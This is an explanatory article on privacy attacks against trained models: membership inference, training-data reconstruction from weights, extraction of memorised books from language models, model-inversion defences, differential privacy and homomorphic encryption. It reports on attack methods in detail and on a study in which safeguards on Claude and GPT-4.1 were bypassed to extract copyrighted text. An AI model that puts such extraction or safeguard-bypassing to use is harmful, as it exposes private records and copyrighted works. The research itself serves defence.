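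For text, even the meaning of membership is unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unseen text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a reworded version of a training text may keep the sensitive facts without matching any of it word for word. Someone worried about exposing their medical history would care about the reworded text.

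### Solving the weights for the data

Membership tests need a candidate record to check. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) showed how to recover training records from certain networks without one, by using the weights to set up an equation whose unknowns are the training data.

Their method relies on a theorem about what happens late in training. Take a network Φ with weights θ that sorts inputs x into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1 and predicted by the sign of Φ. After the network classifies every training record correctly, the loss can still fall, because larger weights produce larger scores. The weights therefore keep growing while their direction settles down. In the limit, the direction satisfies the conditions for a solution of this problem:

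minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training record i.

The constraint demands that the network get every record right by a margin of at least 1. The standard conditions for such problems, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, then give, after rescaling the weights,

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇_θ Φ(θ; xᵢ) measures how the score for record i changes with each weight. The trained weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients at the training records. The multiplier λᵢ is zero unless record i lies exactly on the margin, so only the records that are hardest to classify contribute to the sum.

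An attacker who holds the weights can compute the right-hand side for any set of made-up inputs. The attack starts with random inputs and multipliers and adjusts both by gradient descent to reduce

‖ θ − Σⱼ λⱼ yⱼ ∇_θ Φ(θ; xⱼ) ‖².

If the search succeeds, some of the candidate inputs turn into training records. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how many records there were. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) notes that it's enough to use more than twice as many candidates as records, with half of the candidates in each class.

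In a network without hidden layers, the gradient is the input. The sum is then a single blend of training images, much like the softmax templates of the 2015 face attack, and nobody could separate it into the individual images. Hidden layers add weights, and each weight gives one equation. Suppose the training set has 500 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has 3,072 values and a multiplier, which makes about 1.5 million unknowns in total. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 4.1 million weights, so there are more equations than unknowns. With 50,000 images there would be about 154 million unknowns, too many for the same network's equations to determine.

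Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Refael and colleagues constructed false training sets that also satisfy these equations, so an attacker needs some outside knowledge of the images as well.

The theorem also has restrictive conditions. Training must take infinitely small steps and continue until every record is correctly classified and the direction of the weights has settled. Multiplying all the weights by a constant must multiply the output by a fixed power of that constant, which rules out skip connections (links that bypass a layer) and, beyond the first layer, bias terms (constants added to a unit's input). Many modern image classifiers have both. *Revealing Model Biases* (2023) notes that the attack recovers only records on the margin. The images in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* were no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, while a chest scan of 1,024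 by 1,024 pixels has about a million values.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* extended the method to more than two classes and to weight decay, a common penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Weight decay also gives a simpler route to the equation. Training comes to rest when the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the data, and for a penalty of strength β that means

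θ = −(1/β) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ Φ(θ; xᵢ),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss at record i. The slope is negative, so this is again a sum of gradients with positive multipliers. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses this kind of relation for membership inference. That is an easier task, because an attacker who already holds candidate records has to solve only for the multipliers.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

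Anyone who knows a company's average salary and every salary but one can work out the missing salary. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies the same problem for trained models, where an attacker has the model and every training record but one and tries to recover the missing record.

For simple models such as logistic regression, the answer comes from a formula. Logistic regression predicts the probability p of an outcome from a weighted sum of a person's attributes. At the end of training with a penalty of strength β,

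βθ + Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ = 0,

where yᵢ is now 1 or 0. The attacker computes the penalty and the terms for all the known records. Whatever is needed to bring the total to zero must be (p − y)x for the missing record. Models of this kind normally include a constant attribute equal to 1, so the entry for the constant reveals p − y, and dividing by it gives the rest. If the missing term is −14 for age and −0.2 for the constant, the missing patient is 70 years old.

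A neural network has no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the missing record from the target's weights. An attacker can create training data for this second network by training many copies of the target, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one. The researchers found that the second network could recover the missing record with high fidelity, and that differential privacy could prevent this with little loss of usefulness.

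Few real attackers know 999 of 1,000 records, but the assumption is a useful worst case because a model that protects the last record from such an attacker also protects it from anyone who knows less. The experiment also showed that ordinary networks can store a detailed copy of a single record, which the arguments about averages and typical members don't settle.

### Text and images from generative models

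A generative model produces text or images of the same kind as its training data, and sometimes reproduces the data itself. With a classifier, an attacker has to work backwards to the data from the labels it returns.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* credits Nicholas Carlini and others with the first demonstration, on GPT-2 in 2021, that large language models can repeat their training text word for word. In 2023 Milad Nasr and others did the same with a deployed chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, using simple, repetitive prompts unrelated to the text it produced. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only strings of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of probable training text. The longest was just over 4,000 characters.

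In 2023, Carlini and others extended the work to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and create new ones from pure noise. Matches are harder to judge with images. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a network trained to detect copies, and tests its method on a generator whose 50,000 training images include 100 that the trainers repeated 50 times each. *Finding DoRI* (2025) distinguishes a verbatim copy from a "template" copy, which keeps the background or one object and varies the rest. A template copy of a chest scan might show the patient's unusual rib in an otherwise invented chest.

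Developers may not notice when an image generator starts to copy its training images, because they usually watch the loss on held-out images and expect it to rise when memorisation begins. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that this loss kept falling throughout training, even as the generator began to reproduce training images.

### How much of a book can come back?

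Books make good test material because their text is public and anyone can check a match. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it produces the other 50. A single attempt gives only a yes or a no, but a researcher with access to the weights can compute the exact probability of the right continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. Even if the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the product is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

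*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to the full text of 200 books, using 14 models whose weights are public. It counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, and measured the share of each book that such passages covered. Most models had memorised little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. For this model, extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of Orwell's *1984*, but under 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. The extraction rate was about 0.6% across random passages from the collection that contained these books, so a low average doesn't rule out that a model has memorised nearly all of a particular book.

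The researchers then gave Llama the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue, supplying only the chapter headings along the way. It produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

Coincidence can't explain this. As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on four books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold, and in one of the books every ordinary passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion.

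Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages written later, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

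They also distinguished what a model has memorised from what anyone could realistically extract. They estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author for comparison. Only 12.3% of the book would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some memorised passages were so unlikely to appear that producing one, at a thousand attempts a second, would take longer than the age of the universe.

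Companies that run commercial chatbots keep the models' weights hidden and try to block long quotations. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the best single run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

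| Model | Had to bypass safeguards first? | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments still recovered no more than 10% of a book. The method failed completely on a novel published in July 2025, as expected.

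A model trained to refuse requests for memorised text still contains that text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that after extra training on a writing task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, although the extra training did not include those books.

The book results prove that a large model can store hundreds of pages nearly word for word, but they don't show how likely it is that a private record can be recovered. A famous book is close to the worst case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet and its opening is widely known. A patient's letter may occur only once in the training data, and a stranger wouldn't know its first line.

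### What makes recovery easier?

A small training set helps the attacker mainly because training goes over it many times. Hayes and colleagues trained one model with one pass over a full dataset and another with two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The membership attack's AUC was 0.62 for the first and 0.74 for the second. With only a single pass, shrinking the dataset didn't consistently help the attack, which did best with about a million passages and worse with either 50,000 or 10 million. A small dataset also helps the attack on the weights, because it leaves fewer unknowns for each equation.

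Duplication has a clearer effect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers several times, the average effect on the model grew in proportion to the number of copies. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, they detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The percentages for two or more copies are rough, because each group had only about 100 pairs, but the trend is clear. The effect also faded over time. Papers and other documents inserted once, in the first sixth of the training run, had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end.

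Hayes and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same dataset and found that the larger ones memorised more. But developers usually give a larger model more data, and then the pattern disappears. The attack's AUC was 0.70 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.55 for one with a billion. Size alone is also a poor guide to a model's risk because models of similar size can differ greatly. Extractable passages covered 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B. A model's design may matter too. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that language models which fill in text by removing noise leaked less on a test of completing personal data than models which write one token after another.

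An attacker needs the weights to solve the KKT equation. Text extraction also takes less computation with the weights, because the attacker can compute a passage's probability directly and search for the most likely continuation instead of sampling repeatedly. But the 2025 chatbot tests show that hiding the weights does not guarantee protection. For membership inference, having another model to compare with may matter more than having the weights. On documents OLMo was trained on once, the usual tests without a comparison model had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.57. Comparing the model with its own published earlier version raised this to 0.60, and comparing it with a second model trained by the same recipe raised it to 0.75.

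The hospital probably trained its classifier on only thousands of scans and used each one many times, both of which help an attacker. But the classifier returns diagnoses instead of scans, so a clinic can't simply prompt it to continue a patient's record. If the cloud company can read the weights, it is in a better position than a clinic to try to recover the scans.

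## Which defences work without encryption?

Without encryption, the hospital can return less information with each answer or change how it trains the classifier. Either change usually reduces accuracy somewhat or adds some computing time. Encryption also takes a lot of computing time, so a fair comparison would use the best of these defences, tested against an attacker who knows about them.

### Giving away less with each answer

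The simplest defences are to round the confidence scores or return only the most likely label. Neither stops the label-only face attack, which uses changes in the label between queries.

Jin and colleagues tried to make those label changes uninformative. Their service makes many copies of each submitted image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Small changes to the image then rarely change the label. They can often certify a distance within which the label almost certainly stays the same, so someone who sees only the label learns almost nothing about which image within that distance the user submitted.

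On a face classifier, this smoothing cut the label-only attack's success rate from 73% to 4%. At another setting, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the classifier kept an accuracy of 98.4%. Increasing the number of noisy copies improved both privacy and accuracy but slowed each query.

The service applies the smoothing only when it answers a query, so the cloud company, or anyone who steals the weights, can run the classifier without it. Jin and colleagues also found that the smoothing doesn't prevent model extraction.

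### Making the classifier harder to invert

Other defences change the classifier itself, so they still apply when somebody steals the weights. MID and BiDO penalise statistical dependence between an image and the network's internal features during training. Their designers reasoned that an attacker can recover less from features that carry less information about the image. TL-DMI starts from a network pretrained on public images and uses the private photographs to train only its later layers.

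Negative label smoothing aims to disrupt the attacker's search. Training normally aims for a confidence of 1 in the right person and 0 in everyone else. With C people in the dataset, label smoothing replaces these targets with

q = (1 − α) e + α/C,

where e is 1 for the right person and 0 for the others. If α is −0.05 and C is 530, the right person's target is about 1.05 and everyone else's is slightly below 0. No confidence can reach such targets, so training never stops pushing and the network becomes extremely overconfident. This distorts the gradients that a generative attack follows.

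Trap-MID trains the classifier to assign a person's name to any image that contains a certain hidden pattern, which serves as a decoy. An attacker searching for an image that scores highly for that name may then find the pattern instead of the person's face, because the pattern is an easy way to get a high score.

These defences did well in published tests, but most of the tests used an attack with fixed settings. Smith and colleagues tested 13 kinds of classifier: one with no defence, eight with defences, three trained with common methods for improving accuracy or robustness, and one that was fragile by design. They used the ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 architectures and two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA.

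The Plug and Play attack was run as published and in two adapted versions. Both adapted versions used a learning rate ten times larger, and so took bigger steps, which can carry a search past dead ends that a defence has created. One version replaced the attack's loss with ordinary cross-entropy, and the other used cross-entropy with negatively smoothed targets, an idea borrowed from the defence. With a smoothing factor of −0.05, the gradient with respect to the target's raw score has a size of about 1.05 − p, where p is the classifier's confidence. At p = 0.999 that is 0.051, compared with 0.001 for ordinary cross-entropy, so the search keeps improving the face after the classifier is confident.

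The generator and the trained classifiers stayed the same. The table gives results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, with the best of the three attacks in the last column.

| Defence | Classifier's accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy, published attack | Attack accuracy, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID (dependence penalty) | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO (dependence penalty) | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
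| TL-DMI (private data trains later layers only) | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID (decoy patterns) | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| RoLSS (removes the last stage's skip connection) | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| MIDRE (erases random parts of training photographs) | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| MixUp (trains on blends of photographs) | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |

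Trap-MID leaked more under the best attack than an undefended classifier did under the published attack. The original evaluation of negative label smoothing tested a different loss and a higher learning rate separately, but never together, so it missed the weakness.

TL-DMI still halved the attack accuracy, though the classifier became about 5 points less accurate. The benefits didn't carry over reliably to other data. On CelebA, the best attack reached 78.1% against the ResNet-152 with MID, compared with 69.5% against the one with no defence. RoLSS held the attack to 7.2% on the same data, but the classifier got barely half of new photographs right.

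On CelebA, the adapted attacks hardly improved on the published attack against the ResNet-152 with negative label smoothing (35.9% instead of 34.0%). When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to a second attack, IF-GMI, attack accuracy rose for only three of the 13 classifiers, although against negative label smoothing it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. Defenders therefore need to test against more than these two variants, because each defence may have its own weak point.

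### Which classifier should judge the faces?

All these percentages depend on the evaluating classifier. Smith and colleagues used both the usual classifier and one they had hardened by training it on images altered to fool it (adversarial training). A hardened classifier has to rely more on visible features, such as the shape of the face, because faint pixel patterns are easy to disturb.

The choice of evaluator changed which classifiers looked safe. Under the published attack, switching to the hardened evaluator raised the measured attack accuracy from 43% to 90% for a strongly hardened classifier and lowered it from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended one. Hardening therefore no longer seemed to protect privacy. Neither evaluator is a human judge, and each may give higher scores to attacks on classifiers that resemble it.

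The gains from adapting the attack don't depend on the choice of evaluator. Under the hardened evaluator, the best attack raised the rate from 6.9% to 47.6% against negative label smoothing and from 23.2% to 65.5% against Trap-MID.

### Does privacy cost robustness?

Some defences reduce leakage, but apparently not for the reason their designers gave. Torp and colleagues measured the dependence between photographs and internal features with the same statistic that the BiDO defence penalises. At the first layer they examined, the penalty had not reduced the dependence, which was 71.7 for an undefended classifier and 73.7 for one trained with BiDO. When they changed BiDO's settings and brought the dependence down to 2.2, attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%. They also trained classifiers on photographs with more than 97% of the pixels deleted, and found no significant gain in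 privacy.

Their own explanation is about which features a classifier uses. It can recognise someone by the eyes and jaw, or by faint patterns that people can't see but that also identify the person in new photographs. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny deliberate change to the image can disrupt them. An attacker who recovers only these patterns doesn't get a recognisable face.

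To test this, Torp and colleagues trained a classifier to be accurate on normal photographs and as easy as possible to fool with altered ones. Attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. Smith and colleagues later tested a classifier of this kind, and the adapted attacks did no better against it than the published one. It was 94.1% accurate on new FaceScrub photographs, but adversarial changes of at most 0.00001 per pixel value cut its accuracy to 11.9%. Such changes are hundreds of times smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A hospital could hardly use a classifier whose diagnoses are so easy to change, and Smith and colleagues treat it as a research tool.

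Under the proposed trade-off, a classifier loses robustness to the extent that it gains privacy. Across the defences MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, Torp and colleagues could predict leakage from a classifier's accuracy on normal and adversarially altered images (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They didn't expect this to hold for defences that interfere with the attacker's gradients.

Smith and colleagues tested this by fitting the relation to 16 classifiers with either no defence or one of those three, then using it to predict leakage from 32 classifiers trained in eight other ways. With the published attack and the usual evaluator, the fit on these held-out cases was 0.60 (on a similar scale) and the typical error was 28 percentage points. With the adapted attacks and the hardened evaluator, the fit improved to 0.74 and the error fell to 16 points. Weak attacks and a poor measure therefore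 explain part of the apparent exception.

An error of 16 points is still too large to certify a particular classifier by its robustness. Fragility doesn't ensure privacy either. On FaceScrub, the ResNet-152 classifiers with TL-DMI and Trap-MID were about equally fragile: both got every image wrong under adversarial changes of 0.0005 per pixel value. Yet the best attack reached 45.9% against TL-DMI and 87.3% against Trap-MID. The trade-off seems to be a real tendency among face classifiers, but with large exceptions.

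### A guarantee for each record

All the training defences described so far rest on experiments, whose results a better attack can overturn. Differential privacy, by contrast, comes with a proof. It adds randomness to training so that the finished network could almost as easily have come from the same dataset with any one record removed.

Formally, let M be a randomised training procedure and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible networks,

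P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose S contains all the networks that misdiagnose a certain scan, and that training without Mrs K's record produces one of them 10% of the time. If δ is negligible, adding her record can raise that probability to at most 11% when ε is 0.1, and to at most 27% when ε is 1. When ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the inequality allows any probability up to 100%.

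The δ term allows for rare failures. It has to be much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of records, because a procedure that publishes one random record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

The definition also limits membership inference. If S is the set of networks for which an attacker's test flags Mrs K as a member, the inequality becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

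With ε at 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can have a true-positive rate much above 2.7%, however much computing power the attacker has.

DP-SGD achieves differential privacy by changing ordinary gradient descent as follows.

1. The computer picks a random batch, including each record with a fixed probability.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
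3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the computer scales it down to length C and keeps its direction.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve whose width is proportional to C.
5. It divides the total by the expected batch size, adjusts the weights and starts again with a new batch.
6. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, works out the ε and δ for all the steps together. In practice the developer chooses ε first and works back to the amount of noise.

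Clipping matters most for unusual records because they tend to have the largest gradients. If the clipping threshold C is 4, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to 4. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether a gradient of that length was included.

The guarantee covers anything people later do with the network. Someone might apply a function f to the weights to produce a result, such as a diagnosis, a copied model or an attempted reconstruction. The result falls in a set T exactly when the weights fall in the set of weights that f maps into T. The definition already covers every set of weights, so the same ε and δ apply to the result. The guarantee therefore holds however many queries the attacker sends, whether or not they hold the weights, whatever else they know, and even if nobody had invented the attack when the hospital trained the network. It weakens only if the hospital uses the same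 records again, for example to train a second network.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not hide facts about the whole population, such as the relation between gene and dose that gave the warfarin attack most of its advantage over guessing. One patient's record has little influence on that relation, so a differentially private formula could reveal it just as well.

The guarantee also applies to one record at a time, and a person may have several. For a patient with 20 scans in the training set, an ε of 1 per scan becomes 20 for the patient, and δ grows as well. This matters for face classifiers because model inversion tries to recover what a person's photographs have in common, and DP-SGD can limit the influence of each photograph while still letting the network learn the face. To hold the label-only face attack to about 21%, Jin and colleagues had to add so much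 noise in DP-SGD that the classifier's accuracy fell to 61.7%. Smoothing the answers instead left accuracy at 98.4%, but it does not help once the attacker has the weights.

### When there are only ten training images

The noise in DP-SGD is a bigger problem for small datasets. For a given clipping bound C and noise setting, DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to a step whether 10 records or 10,000 contribute to it. The sum of 10,000 clipped gradients can easily be larger than noise that would obscure the sum of 10.

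Many medical datasets are small, since a hospital may see only ten cases of a rare disease. A common solution is transfer learning. The hospital takes a large network pretrained on other images, freezes most of it (the backbone) and trains only a small final part (the head) on its own scans.

Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, tried to recover training images from the weights of such heads. Their attacker knows the architecture, the training method, the number of training images and the general kind of image, but doesn't know any of the images or the random initial weights. Balle and colleagues studied a much stronger attacker, who knows every record but one. If the attacker doesn't know the size of the training set, a separate attack may reveal it, and DP-SGD can't prevent that because the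 size is a property of the whole dataset.

The attacker first trains many heads, each on a few images of the right kind, and saves each head's weights together with its images. Training one head is quick, so the researchers could do this 2.56 million times for each experiment. They then trained a second network, the reconstructor, to take a head's weights and output an image as close as possible to one of the images that head was trained on. This took up to 72 hours on one graphics card. To attack a real model, the attacker feeds the weights of that model's head to the reconstructor.

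A reconstruction counted as a success if it was at least as close to a training image as images in the collection typically are to their nearest neighbours. To measure the false-positive rate, the researchers gave the reconstructor random weights with the same statistical spread as real ones and counted how often its output still matched a training image. With ten training images, the true-positive rate was 63.6% and the false-positive rate was 1.8% for handwritten digits. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, the rates were 38.8% and 6.3%. The table shows the true-positive rates when the researchers set the required closeness to give a false-positive rate of 1%.

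| Images to recover | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Animals and vehicles | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| One person's face | 38.5% | 4.3% |

In the face experiment, only a tenth of the training images showed the person the head was trained to recognise, so a training set of ten images included just one photograph of that person.

The attack is much weaker with 40 images, because a generic face or digit is then more likely to be close to one of them by chance. With the original standard, the face attack succeeded 34.1% of the time, but the false-positive rate was 10.2%. The images were also at most 64 by 64 pixels, so the results don't show that an attacker could recover a full-size chest scan.

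Stopping training early didn't help the defender. Heads for digits and heads for animals and vehicles leaked about as much after one pass over the data as after 512. The attacker also doesn't need a perfectly matched image collection. A reconstructor trained on photographs of other kinds of object still recovered 17.1% of the animal and vehicle images, with a false-positive rate of 4.4%.

Maciazek and Allison then used DP-SGD to train heads for the digits and for the animals and vehicles. They considered the attack defeated when its true-positive rate was at most 1.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that point, the reconstructions had lost most of their detail.

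| Images | Number of training images | Largest ε that stopped the attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 7.2 | over 30 points |
| Handwritten digits | 40 | 6.0 | just over 10 points |
| Animals and vehicles | 10 | 15.5 | over 30 points |
| Animals and vehicles | 40 | 41.8 | just over 10 points |

At 40 images, the developer gives up about 10 points of accuracy to stop an attack that succeeded only about 5% of the time. At ten images, the attack is a serious threat, but losing more than 30 points of accuracy could make the classifier useless.

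Even with that loss of accuracy, the formal guarantee is very weak. With ε at 7.2, e^ε is about 1,300, and at 41.8 it is more than a billion billion. The researchers set δ to N^(−1.1), which is about 0.08 for ten images. A procedure that published a random training image three times out of four would meet that standard. DP-SGD does not do this, but the evidence that it protects the images at these settings comes from the experiment, and a stronger attack could change the result. Adding enough noise to make the guarantee meaningful would reduce accuracy further.

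A hospital with thousands of scans of each disease is in a much better position, because this attack gets less reliable as the training set grows. Balle and colleagues also found that differential privacy could stop even their better-informed attacker with little loss of usefulness. For the hospital with ten scans, Maciazek and Allison only suggested future research into a more tailored form of differential privacy, or into training on a small artificial dataset distilled from the real one.

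## How can a computer work on data it cannot read?

The defences described so far protect the hospital's training data, but they don't stop the server from seeing a new scan that a clinic sends it to classify.

Homomorphic encryption can hide it. The clinic encrypts the scan, the server computes on the ciphertext and produces an encrypted diagnosis, and the clinic decrypts that. For data x and a computation f, the defining property is

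Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x).

Enc and Dec stand for encryption and decryption, and Eval is the procedure the server runs on ciphertexts in place of f. Decrypting Eval's output gives the result of computing f on the plaintexts (the original, readable data).

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that this might be possible for every computation, but they couldn't find a secure way to do it. The first solution came three decades later from Gentry (2009), in *A fully homomorphic encryption scheme*, his doctoral thesis. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, a later article for a wider audience, compares the idea to a jeweller who doesn't trust her workers. She locks gold and diamonds in a clear box with gloves built into the side. The workers can assemble a ring inside the box, but only she can open it and take the ring out. (The analogy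 is imperfect, since the workers can see the diamonds and the server can't see the data.)

Gentry also requires that decrypting a result take no more effort than decrypting a fresh ciphertext, however complicated f is. Without this requirement, a scheme could satisfy the equation by having the server return the encrypted scan with a description of f, leaving the clinic to decrypt the scan and do all the computation itself.

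The server only needs to add and multiply. If x and y are bits, then "x and y" is xy, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Programmers can build any computation of fixed size from these operations.

But the server must do the same work whatever the data contains. To find a name in a sorted list of a million names, an ordinary program checks the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats, so it needs about 20 checks. A server working on an encrypted list has to process all million entries, because skipping any would reveal that the name wasn't among them.

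### Who holds which key?

The client generates the keys. It keeps the secret key, which decrypts data, and can share the public key, which encrypts data, with anyone. The evaluation keys let a server carry out operations such as multiplication. They contain information about the secret key in encrypted form, so the server can compute with them but can't use them to decrypt.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, describe the usual arrangement for running a model on private inputs, in which the client holds the input and the secret key, while the server holds the model, the public key and the evaluation keys. If the cloud company generated the keys and kept the secret one, it could decrypt every scan.

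### Hiding a number in a noisy equation

Most current schemes are based on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). A toy version can use small numbers, with all arithmetic done modulo 101, so 101 counts as 0 and 108 counts as 7. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) compares this arithmetic to the hours on a clock.

Let the secret key be s = (3, 5). To encrypt the message 2, the client first multiplies it by 10, which leaves room for a small error. The client then picks two random numbers, a = (7, 11), and a small random error, +1, and computes

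b = 7×3 + 11×5 + 20 + 1 = 97.

The ciphertext consists of a = (7, 11) and b = 97. To encrypt the message 3, the client picks new random numbers, a = (20, 4), and the error −2:

b = 20×3 + 4×5 + 30 − 2 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101.

The server adds the two ciphertexts number by number and gets a = (27, 15) and b = 97 + 7 = 104, or 3. It has added the messages without knowing either of them. To decrypt, the client subtracts the inner product of a with the secret key:

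3 − (27×3 + 15×5) = 3 − 156 = −153, which is 49 modulo 101.

Dividing by 10 gives 4.9, which rounds to 5, the sum of 2 and 3. The two errors, +1 and −2, add up to −1, which rounding removes.

The errors keep the key secret. Without them, anyone who knew the messages in two ciphertexts would have two equations in two unknowns and could solve them with school algebra. The errors make each equation only approximately true. Solving the system means multiplying equations by large numbers and subtracting them from each other, which also multiplies the errors until they obscure the answer.

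That only helps when there are many unknowns. This toy example has 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible keys, which a computer could try in an instant. In *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues list parameters that they estimate are as hard to break as a 128-bit key is to guess. In one typical set, the secret has 16,384 numbers instead of two, and the modulus can have up to 430 bits, or about 130 decimal digits.

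In the toy scheme, the client needs the secret key to encrypt. To let others encrypt without it, the client can publish a list of encryptions of zero as a public key. Anyone can add up a random selection of these to get a new encryption of zero, then add 10 times their message to b. The errors must be small enough that the total still rounds correctly.

### What can the server tell?

The basic guarantee is that someone without the secret key can't tell which of two messages a ciphertext holds. Suppose the cloud company picks two scans, one of healthy lungs and one showing pneumonia. The clinic flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it, and gives the company the ciphertext. The company should be unable to guess which scan was encrypted noticeably more than half the time. Cryptographers call this guarantee semantic security, or IND-CPA security.

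In LWE, a noisy equation has the form b = a·s + e, where a is random, s is the secret and e is the small error. Security rests on the assumption that nobody can efficiently distinguish a collection of such pairs (a, b) from pairs of completely random numbers. A ciphertext is one of these pairs with the scaled message added to b. Adding any message to a random number modulo 101 gives another random number, so if b looks random before the client adds the message, it looks just as random afterwards.

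Encryption must also be random. If the message 2 always produced the same ciphertext, the company could encrypt every likely message with the public key and look for a match. In the toy scheme, each encryption uses a new value of a and a new error. Randomness hides results as well as inputs. Gentry gives the example of a cloud company that searches a client's encrypted files and returns the three that match. The company can't tell which of its stored files they are, because the returned ciphertexts look different from the stored ones.

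Computing on ciphertexts does not make them easier to break, because the server only performs steps that any attacker with the public material could also perform. Showing that the evaluation keys do not help an attacker requires a separate assumption.

Semantic security doesn't hide the size of a message or when the client sent it. It also assumes that the attacker never sees decrypted results, and some attacks exploit those results. And it doesn't stop anyone from altering a ciphertext. In the toy scheme, adding 10 to b raises the hidden message by 1, whatever the message was. A dishonest server could therefore change a diagnosis without reading it. For this reason, the usual analysis assumes a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees.

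### Why is multiplication harder than addition?

The error in a sum is the sum of the errors. If the client encrypts the message 1 three times, with an error of +2 each time, and the server adds the ciphertexts, the total decrypts to 36 and rounds to 4 instead of 3. Real schemes leave much more room for error, so a server can do many additions before this happens.

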